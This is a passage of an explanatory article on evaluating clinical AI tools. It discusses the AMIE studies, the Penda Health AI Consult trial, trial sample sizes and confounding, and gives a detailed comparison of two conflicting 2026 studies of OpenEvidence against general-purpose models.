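The AI alone scored highest every time, but physicians who used it gained between a tenth and nine-tenths of its advantage. The first two studies both used GPT-4, so the choice of model is a poor predictor of how much physicians will benefit. The tasks, scoring and physicians also differed, and each GPT-4 study used only five or six cases. To learn how doctors will perform with a tool, an evaluator has to test doctors using it, as the cardiology trial did with AMIE.

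### Patients played by actors

AMIE, Google's experimental medical system, has also taken the doctor's place in conversations. In *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* (2026), Liévin, Palepu and colleagues compared a version of it with 21 primary care physicians in 100 scenarios. Actors played the patients and came back for further visits, so the system had to adjust its plan as the illness developed. Both AMIE and the physicians had to ask questions to get the facts, a skill that a single answer to a written case cannot test.

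According to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, 95% of AMIE's plans for the first visit were appropriate overall, compared with 72% of the physicians'. Nature Asia (2026) reports that AMIE matched the physicians at reasoning about management, specified treatments and tests more precisely, and followed guidelines better.

The physicians were at a disadvantage because they had to use an unfamiliar text chat and couldn't look through a patient's record, as they would in a clinic. AMIE's advantage in following guidelines is also less impressive given that the researchers designed it to base its reasoning on authoritative medical sources. And following guidelines isn't always best. The doctor of the 87-year-old with swollen legs was right to depart from them.

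Whether a plan is "appropriate" is again an expert's opinion, and an actor can't show how the plan would affect a real patient. If AMIE prescribes too high a dose, the actor isn't harmed because they don't take it. The researchers say that AMIE needs more work before it is ready for clinical care. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) describes Google's later test of AMIE in a primary care clinic. A feasibility study can show whether such conversations are practical, but not whether they improve patients' health.

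### Real visits in Nairobi

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied AI Consult, a tool that ran on GPT-4o, in routine care at 15 clinics run by Penda Health, a company in Nairobi. Most of the clinicians were clinical officers, non-physicians who train for three years and then do a one-year internship. AI Consult checked the record as the clinician filled it in. It showed green if it found no problem, yellow for advice the clinician could ignore, and red for a safety problem that the clinician had to acknowledge before continuing.

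Penda randomly gave the tool to about half the clinicians in each clinic. The paper's stated total is 39,849 visits, although its two groups add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know about the tool, reviewed the records of 5,666 visits and scored them from 1 to 5 in four areas. A score of 1 or 2 meant a clinically important error. The error rates below are approximate, calculated from the published reductions.

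| Area | Errors without AI Consult | Errors with AI Consult | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% |
| Tests | 35% | 31% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% |

The reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors stayed about the same after the researchers adjusted for differences between clinicians and clinics. This is good evidence that the tool changed what clinicians did or recorded, but weaker evidence about the care itself, because the physician reviewers saw only the records. Clinicians with AI Consult wrote longer notes, about 600 characters by the end of the study compared with 490 for the others. If the tool led a clinician to write down a symptom they would have asked about anyway, the reviewers would see better care when only the note had improved. The largest reduction in errors was in history-taking,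 where this problem is probably worst.

When two physicians reviewed the same visit, they agreed poorly on whether it contained an error, with kappas from 0.22 to 0.29. If reviewers make the same kinds of random mistakes in both groups, the measured difference shrinks, as it does with an imperfect LLM judge, so the true reductions could be larger. But the 57% and 49% are unreliable, because a stricter or more lenient panel would have changed both. OpenAI supplied the model, funded the study, helped analyse it and selected the reviewers, which is another reason for others to replicate it.

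The study also shows that a tool's effect depends heavily on how a clinic introduces it. During the first month, clinicians with AI Consult left almost as many red alerts unresolved as the other group, whose alerts were generated in the background but never shown to them. Managers then began coaching clinicians and showing them how often they each left alerts unresolved. The share of their visits with an unresolved red alert fell from between 35% and 40% to 20%. The reduction in treatment errors was 4% in the first month, too small to distinguish from chance, and 13% afterwards. Penda also improved the software's speed and prompts during the first month, so coaching alone doesn't account for the improvement. The underlying model was GPT-4o throughout, and a review of its advice alone could not have predicted the difference.

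### What happened to Penda's patients

Penda called patients eight days after their visits. Of those who answered, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.23). The 95% interval, calculated from the published counts, runs from about 0.1 percentage points higher in the AI group to about 1.1 points lower. The result is therefore compatible with both no benefit and a quarter fewer patients still feeling ill. About 60% of patients had no outcome data, so Korom and colleagues treat the comparison as exploratory.

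Physicians found treatment errors in about half of the visits, yet 96% of the patients who answered felt better. This is possible because many illnesses seen in primary care get better without the right treatment. For example, an unnecessary antibiotic for a cold is an error, but the patient will usually recover anyway, and the harm, such as bacteria that resist the drug, may affect other people.

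Patients' behaviour can be a misleading measure of quality. Of the patients who received inappropriate drugs, 7.9% went on to seek care outside Penda, compared with 12.3% of those whose drugs were all appropriate, so an evaluator who counted further visits as failures would have rewarded the worse prescribing. Korom and colleagues suggest that patients were more satisfied when they got medicine, whether or not they needed it.

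Staff also filed 12 safety reports, seven in the AI group and five in the other, with one death in each group. Penda's reviewers concluded that AI Consult's advice had not actively caused harm in any of them. They thought that heeding its alerts might have prevented harm in six, including both deaths. Twelve reports are far too few to compare the groups, and staff can report only the harm they notice. The conclusions about cause also still relied on clinicians' review of the records.

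Visits also took longer with AI Consult, a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it. A busy clinic without time to spare might see fewer patients as a result, and a study that follows only the patients it does see would miss the effect on those it could not.

### Why outcome trials need so many patients

Serious harm is fortunately uncommon, which makes a change in it hard to detect. The usual formula for the number of patients in each arm of a trial is

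n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the rates without and with AI. The 1.96 corresponds to a significance level of 5%, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. To detect a fall in adverse events from 2% to 1.5%, a trial needs

7.85 × (0.0196 + 0.0148) / 0.005² ≈ 10,800

patients per arm.

| What the trial counts | Without AI | With AI | Patients per arm |
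|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment errors as judged by physicians, at Penda's rates | 56.6% | 49.4% | 750 |
| Adverse events, if AI prevents half | 2% | 1% | 2,300 |
| Adverse events, if AI prevents a quarter | 2% | 1.5% | 10,800 |
| Patients not feeling better, at Penda's rates | 4.3% | 3.8% | 24,400 |
| Rarer adverse events, if AI prevents a quarter | 0.2% | 0.15% | 110,000 |

When physicians judge the records, about 750 visits per arm would be enough to detect Penda's apparent effect on treatment. Detecting its apparent effect on how patients felt would take about 24,400 patient answers per arm, more than 30 times that number. Only 38.5% of patients answered the follow-up call, so Penda would have needed about 63,000 visits per arm to get that many answers.

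These numbers are correct only if patients' outcomes are independent. They usually aren't, because a trial of a tool for doctors has to randomise doctors, and each doctor's habits affect all of that doctor's patients. If each doctor treats 200 patients and the correlation between those patients' outcomes is 0.01, the design effect, the same correction that applies to clustered votes, is 1 + 199 × 0.01 = 2.99. The trial then needs about 32,000 patients instead of 10,800.

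A hospital group that enrolled 1,000 patients a month, half in each arm, would need almost 22 months to reach 10,800 per arm, and more than five years to reach 32,000. Models change much faster. The best published score on PhysicianBench rose from 46% in May 2026 to 62% that autumn. By the time a trial ends, the hospital may no longer be able to buy the model it tested.

A trial of an older model remains useful if its result came largely from how the tool fitted into the work, such as the timing of Penda's alerts. It is weaker evidence of whether the new model makes a dangerous mistake that the old one did not. A practical compromise is to run the trial on the service as a whole, allow planned model updates, and have physicians review each new version's answers to a fixed set of cases before it goes live. Halfway through the trial, the evaluator can also check whether physicians are finding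 fewer errors, long before there are enough adverse events to analyze.

### Confounding, delay and luck

Hospitals could reach large numbers sooner by comparing past patients whose doctors used AI with those whose doctors did not. The trouble is confounding, meaning that the two groups differ in other ways that affect the result. Suppose 1,000 patients have difficult illnesses, with a 10% risk of an adverse event, and another 1,000 have simple ones, with a 1% risk. Doctors consult the AI for 800 of the difficult cases and 200 of the simple ones, and it makes no difference to anybody. The patients whose doctors used it will have an adverse event rate of

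(800 × 0.10 + 200 × 0.01) / 1,000 = 8.2%,

while the others will have a rate of 2.8%. The useless but harmless tool appears to have nearly tripled the danger. If doctors used it mainly for simple cases, it would appear to save lives.

Statistical adjustment helps only if the records show which cases were difficult, and a doctor's unease about a patient often goes unrecorded. Randomisation solves this problem, but an evaluator can reintroduce it by comparing people who used the tool with those who did not. In the NOHARM study, physicians who used AI did better than those who did not, and the difference was larger than the one between the randomised groups. Wu and colleagues rightly treat that comparison as exploratory, since more skilled or careful physicians may have been more willing to use the AI.

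Harm can also appear too late for a study to measure. A missed drug interaction may cause bleeding within days, but an omitted recommendation to repeat a lung scan may matter only when a tumour appears two years later. Penda could not have detected such an error by calling after eight days. But a physician who reads the discharge summary can see at once that it doesn't mention the scan.

Good decisions can also have bad results. Suppose the 88-year-old with the head injury takes warfarin to prevent a stroke, and her doctors follow an AI's advice to stop it for two weeks because of the risk of bleeding in the brain. If bleeding was the greater danger, the advice was right, even if she has a stroke on the tenth day. Another patient might follow an AI's advice to keep taking warfarin with an antibiotic that strengthens its effect, and avoid harm only because a nurse happened to order a blood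 test. Judging the advice by these two outcomes would rank the dangerous advice above the good advice.

Such luck evens out over thousands of randomised patients but not in a single case, so a hospital investigating the stroke still needs physicians to judge whether the advice was sound. They should see the record only as it stood when the doctors stopped the warfarin, and give their verdict before they learn about the stroke.

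## Reading a finished study: two 2026 comparisons with opposite results

In June 2026, two teams published evaluations in which physicians compared the clinical tool OpenEvidence with three leading general-purpose models. The physicians didn't know which system had written each answer, and the main questions came from clinicians at work. OpenEvidence finished below all three models in one study and above all three in the other.

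### The NYU study

The study from NYU Langone Health, a hospital group in New York, at first had no physician reviewers. *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared three general models with OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI (a chatbot built on a widely used medical reference work) on 1,000 questions from MedQA and HealthBench. The general models did better than the two clinical tools.

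Nature Medicine's *Peer Review File* (2026) contains the referees' reports on the work and the team's replies. One referee objected that OpenAI had written HealthBench, supplied the only judge and made one of the top-scoring models. The questions were also public, so the general models could have seen them in training. No physician had checked any of the answers, and nobody had looked for harmful advice. The referee thought revision alone could not fix these problems. The other referee was friendlier but added that a test on public questions partly measures how new a model is.

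The team responded by adding a test with physicians, which it now considers its main evidence. Nature Medicine published the revised article, *General-Purpose Large Language Models Outperform Specialized Clinical AI Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, on June 12, 2026. The researchers sampled 100 queries that clinicians had typed into NYU's private version of GPT. They collected answers from newer general models, the two clinical tools and Google's AI Overview, the free summary above its search results. Three of twelve US physicians, assigned at random, scored each answer from 1 to 4 on correctness, completeness, safety and clarity.

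| System | Average score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.52 |
| Google AI Overview | 3.27 |
| OpenEvidence | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 3.17 |

Every statistically significant difference was between one of the top three systems and one of the bottom three.

The physicians agreed poorly on single answers, with an alpha of 0.10 to 0.20 depending on the dimension. The team points out that 89% to 95% of paired scores were within one point of each other. But two people choosing at random on a four-point scale would be that close 62.5% of the time, and more often if they mostly used 3 and 4.

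The physicians agreed much more on how the systems ranked. Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement between rankings to 1 for identical rankings, was 0.65. This is equivalent to an average correlation of 0.62 between two physicians' rankings. Each physician scored about 25 answers from each system, so much of the random error in single scores averaged out.

The team also reports that all 12 physicians ranked the general models above the clinical tools. They can't all have put the three general models in the top three places, because W would then have been at least 0.77, and it was 0.65. Some of them probably ranked Google's summary above a general model. Still, a W of 0.65 makes it very unlikely that one or two unusual reviewers produced the result. All 12 could have shared a bias, though, such as a preference for the way general models lay out their answers.

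### The study with OpenEvidence's questions

OpenEvidence contacted a second group of researchers three days after the NYU article appeared, according to *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?* (Palmer, 2026). Feng and colleagues released their preprint less than two weeks later.

The questions came from the more than seven million that physicians asked OpenEvidence between June 7 and 14. The sample contained 100 questions from each of 36 specialties, and Claude Opus 4.6 lightly reworded them to protect privacy. OpenEvidence emailed 12,000 physicians, and 149 took part. They made 1,156 side-by-side comparisons on 620 of the questions, with each physician reviewing questions in their own specialty. The table gives the win differences from the main analysis, in which reviewers saw the answers without citations.

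| Dimension | OpenEvidence | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 24.7 | −2.1 | −1.5 | −21.1 |
| Usefulness for care | 29.6 | 3.5 | −13.7 | −19.4 |
| Source quality | 38.8 | −2.7 | −14.1 | −22.1 |
| Ease of checking | 26.2 | 0.5 | −8.6 | −18.0 |
| Completeness | 30.9 | 3.1 | −3.8 | −30.2 |

The 95% interval for OpenEvidence's lead in accuracy runs from 18.4 to 30.8 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it. But many of the preferences were slight. When Feng and colleagues counted only "much better" and "much worse" as wins and losses, the lead fell to 9.6 points. Physicians found OpenEvidence more accurate than Claude in 38% of comparisons, and in the other 62% they called a tie or preferred Claude.

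Agreement between reviewers was low here too. Weighted kappa was 0.09 for ease of checking and between 0.23 and 0.38 for the other dimensions. The higher figures are only "fair" even on the lenient Landis and Koch scale, though Feng and colleagues call them "moderate to high". They also report agreement of 74% to 77%, counting any two votes within one step of each other as agreement. Random votes on their five-point scale would agree 52% of the time by that rule.

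### The two designs

| | NYU team | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 100 from NYU's private GPT service | 620 from OpenEvidence's users, lightly reworded |
| Reviewers | 12 physicians, no reported matching by specialty | 149 physicians, matched by specialty |
| Method | Scores from 1 to 4 on four dimensions | Side-by-side choices on five dimensions |
| Formatting | Each system's own | Identical for all systems |
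| General models | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 |
| OpenEvidence version | Website, February 2026 | Direct software connection, June 2026 |
| Answer length | Not matched | Not matched, but analysed separately |
| Refusals | UpToDate 19%, Google 6%, others 1% to 3% | No separate count |
| Funding and data access | Queries from the authors' hospital, full set not public | OpenEvidence supplied the questions and paid reviewers; questions, answers and ratings public |

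### Whose questions

Each team drew its questions from the log of a product related to one of the competitors, and each log probably favoured that competitor. Adam Rodman, a physician who directs AI programs at a research centre, says in *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) that he looks up drug doses in OpenEvidence but takes tricky cases to a general model. If many doctors do the same, OpenEvidence's log will be full of look-ups, which OpenEvidence handles well, and a hospital's GPT log will contain more of the work that suits GPT.

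Feng and colleagues may have widened this difference by excluding requests to translate, summarise or write documents. The NYU scoring guide made an exception for queries that asked for patient-friendly language, which suggests that some of NYU's queries were writing tasks.

Eric Oermann, the senior author of the NYU article, told Palmer that NYU's queries were short and OpenEvidence's far longer. The 20 random examples that Feng and colleagues print don't fit this description well, because nearly all are one short sentence, such as a question about the size that separates a lung nodule from a mass. The type of question seems a more likely cause of the opposite results than its length.

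To test whether the source of the questions mattered, Feng and colleagues repeated the comparison on 187 HealthBench questions. OpenEvidence still led on accuracy, by 14.1 points (interval 3.3 to 25.3), so its lead doesn't depend entirely on questions from its own users. The drop from 24.7 points could reflect an advantage on those users' questions or just chance, because the two intervals overlap.

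The NYU team also used HealthBench and found that the general models did better, so the two teams reached opposite results on samples from the same public collection. In the NYU study, three language models marked the HealthBench answers against OpenAI's rubrics, while in the other, physicians compared them side by side. The source of the questions therefore can't fully explain the conflict, and the way the teams judged the answers probably matters too.

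### Formatting, refusals and length

The NYU team left each system's formatting unchanged, and OpenEvidence's lowest score was for clarity, at 2.84. When a referee suggested matching the length or format of the answers, the team declined, arguing that layout is part of what a clinician gets from a product. Keeping the original formatting is reasonable if the goal is to help a hospital decide what to buy, but it makes it harder to tell whether OpenEvidence's medical content was any worse.

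If the overall score is a plain average of the four dimensions, OpenEvidence averaged

(4 × 3.24 − 2.84) / 3 = 3.37

on correctness, completeness and safety. Suppose Claude, with an overall 3.52, scored 3.6 for clarity. It would then average 3.49 on the other three, and its lead would shrink from 0.28 to 0.12. Formatting could therefore account for more than half of the gap between those two systems.

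The NYU physicians may have marked OpenEvidence down partly for layout problems that its users never see. The NYU researchers had to type each query into its website by hand and save the answer. Feng and colleagues used a direct software connection because copying from the website can spoil the formatting or cut off text. One paediatrician told Spichak that he gets better answers from OpenEvidence partly because of its layout.

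The NYU team's own analysis of reviewers' comments casts doubt on its conclusion that OpenEvidence's weakness was "communication, not knowledge". The team sorted 101 comments on low-scoring answers by type of error, and a comment could mention several types.

| Type of error | OpenEvidence | Three general models combined |
|---|---|---|
| Disorganised | 13 | 4 |
| Safety-critical omission | 12 | 10 |
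| Incomplete | 15 | 17 |
| Factual error | 4 | 7 |

OpenEvidence drew more comments about dangerous omissions than the three general models combined. But the team rightly treats these counts as preliminary, because comments were optional and one or two reviewers who commented often could have greatly influenced the results.

Refusals matter much more for UpToDate's score than for OpenEvidence's. If reviewers gave every refusal a 1 on all four dimensions, UpToDate's answers to the other 81% of queries would average (3.17 − 0.19 × 1) / 0.81 = 3.68, slightly above Gemini's overall score. UpToDate would then look like a good tool that often declines to answer, rather than the worst of the six. If the averages leave refusals out, 3.17 is the average for the answers themselves. OpenEvidence refused at most 3% of queries, so the same calculation raises its score by no more than 0.07, and refusals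 can't explain its position.

Length could also have affected the result in either study. Feng and colleagues found that OpenEvidence led on accuracy by 35.9 points when its answer was longer and by 17.2 when it was shorter, so length can't be the only reason for its lead. But length may explain much of GPT-5.5's poor result. GPT-5.5 usually wrote the shorter answer and trailed when it did, but it was about level on accuracy when its answer was longer.

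Instructing the general models to write fuller answers for a physician might have changed that. Feng and colleagues gave them little such guidance, while OpenEvidence's developers had tuned their product for physicians. This favoured OpenEvidence, but the comparison is fair if the aim is to compare the products as a doctor would find them.

### Versions and reviewers

The general models in the second study were mostly newer, which should have helped them, so their versions probably don't explain OpenEvidence's win. Gemini 3.1 Pro was well ahead of OpenEvidence in the first study, which tested a preview version, but behind it in the second. OpenEvidence may have improved between February and June.

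With a direct connection, a company that knows researchers are testing its product could also give them a better version than its customers get. There is no evidence that OpenEvidence did this, but the NYU team avoided the doubt by typing its questions into the public website.

Having 149 specialty-matched reviewers helps in judging accuracy. NYU's smaller panel may have given more weight to fluent writing. Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher who took no part in either study, told Spichak that the NYU scoring would favour general models because they are more fluent and conversational. The size of this effect is unclear because neither team had both specialists and generalists judge the same answers.

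About half of the reviewers in the second study had OpenEvidence accounts and might have recognised or preferred its style. OpenEvidence led on accuracy by 33.8 points among account holders and by 22.6 among the rest. (These figures combine answers shown with and without citations.) Familiarity may have increased the lead, but it doesn't explain all of it.

Only 1.2% of the physicians whom OpenEvidence emailed completed the evaluation. Doctors willing to answer a survey from an AI company may differ from others, and comparing users with non-users doesn't remove that difference. But for it to favor OpenEvidence, the respondents would still have needed some reason to prefer its answers without knowing which ones they were.

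### The dispute

OpenEvidence publicly attacked the NYU study and, Spichak reports, asked Nature Medicine to retract it and apologise. Its scientific objections were mostly to MedQA and HealthBench. It argued that the general models had already seen the questions and that HealthBench rewards trivial matters of style. In one example quoted in Kucharski's *Benchmark bickering*, OpenEvidence lost 20% for leaving out a particular email header.

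These are fair criticisms of the public tests, and the referees had already made some of them. Kucharski confirmed from the review record that the team added the physician test only after the referees objected. But that is how peer review should work. Contamination doesn't affect the physician test, because NYU's queries had never been public. OpenEvidence's better objection to that test is that the team didn't explain clearly how it selected the 100 queries.

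The company has also used exam results when they suited it. Three months after the dispute began, it publicised its new model's perfect score on MedQA, according to *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* (Bruce, 2026).

UpToDate complained that the NYU sample was small and impossible to reproduce, and that the study lacked "a rigorous clinical reference standard". UpToDate is right about reproducibility, since outsiders can't rerun the test without the full set of queries. Its objection about the reference standard is weaker, because most such questions have no single correct answer. That objection would also apply equally to the study by Feng and colleagues, whose result UpToDate's rival OpenEvidence prefers.

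Most seriously, OpenEvidence questioned the NYU authors' motive, saying that they had asked for access to its software to build a competing product and that the paper "coincidentally appeared" after the company refused. Oermann told Spichak that the team stood by the study and had disclosed relevant interests as its institution and the journal required, but he declined to say more. The exchange between the company and the authors was private, so outsiders can't judge the accusation.

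### Interests on both sides

A party with a stake in the result can affect a study only through the decisions it controls, so asking which decisions those were is more useful than asking whether it had a stake.

According to OpenEvidence's criticism in Palmer, NYU clinicians already used a GPT service and the hospital was developing its own clinical model. The study team chose the source of the queries, kept the original formatting and decided how to describe the result. It couldn't easily influence the scores, because the 12 physicians didn't know which system they were scoring.

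OpenEvidence had more control over its study than a company usually should. It approached the researchers after a damaging result, helped design the data collection, supplied the questions, emailed the physicians and paid them. None of the authors is affiliated with the company. They planned the analysis in advance, and the lead author ran it without knowing which system was which. These precautions protect the analysis well, but they can't undo a bias in the questions or in which physicians received and answered the emails, though others can check the public data for one.

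A company's choice of partners can bias the evidence even if every study it supports is honest. Daniel Nadler, OpenEvidence's chief executive, told Palmer that the company will give researchers software access case by case, provided it can advise them on how to test properly. He ruled out multiple-choice benchmarks. If companies help only with tests they expect to do well on, the published results will make the products look better than they are. Researchers can still enter questions by hand, but Oermann's team found this very slow, which limits the size of studies done without a company's help.

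### What the studies support together

OpenEvidence's medical content may be at least competitive on the look-up questions its users ask, while its answers to a hospital's more varied queries, shown as the website presented them in February, pleased physicians less. The two results are compatible with this conclusion, but they don't show whether general models are better than specialised ones. UpToDate took part only in the NYU study, so the second study gives no evidence for or against its low score.

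NOHARM, the test of harmful recommendations, gives some support to the specialised tools. Palmer reports that the four clinical tools tested, including OpenEvidence, each made potentially severe errors in at most 5.4% of cases, compared with 8.9% for the best general model. The NYU team found no significant difference in harmful content or hallucinations, but its test had little power to detect one. The published test statistics fit two harmful answers and one hallucination among the 600 answers, although they also fit some other counts.

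Agreement on single answers was low in both studies, so neither ranking shows that a particular answer from the winning system is safe.

One experiment could separate most of the explanations. An independent group would take 100 of NYU's queries and 100 of OpenEvidence's and submit all 200 to the public version of every system in the same week. Physicians in the relevant specialty would see each pair of answers in either the original layouts or a common layout, chosen at random. They would score each answer separately and then say which they preferred.

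| If OpenEvidence | The likely cause of the conflict is |
|---|---|
| Leads on its own queries and trails on NYU's, in either layout | The source of the questions |
| Leads in the common layout and trails in the original, on either set | Formatting |
| Trails on scores but leads in direct comparisons | The method of judging |
| Leads or trails throughout | Something else, such as versions or reviewers |

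To check the last possibility, the group could add the answers the NYU team saved in February and see whether the new physicians score them as the original 12 did.

The experiment need not be large. In the second study, physicians found OpenEvidence more accurate than GPT-5.5 in 45.0% of comparisons and less accurate in 14.7%. With votes that variable, detecting a 25-point change in the win difference, about the size of OpenEvidence's whole lead, takes

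7.85 × (0.505 + 0.505) / 0.25² ≈ 130

comparisons from each source of questions, or 260 in total. The same comparisons can test the effect of layout, because the group assigns layouts at random within each source. Doubling the number to allow for clustering by reviewer and question gives about 520, less than half of what Feng and colleagues collected in June. The main obstacle is access, since NYU would have to share its queries with the group.
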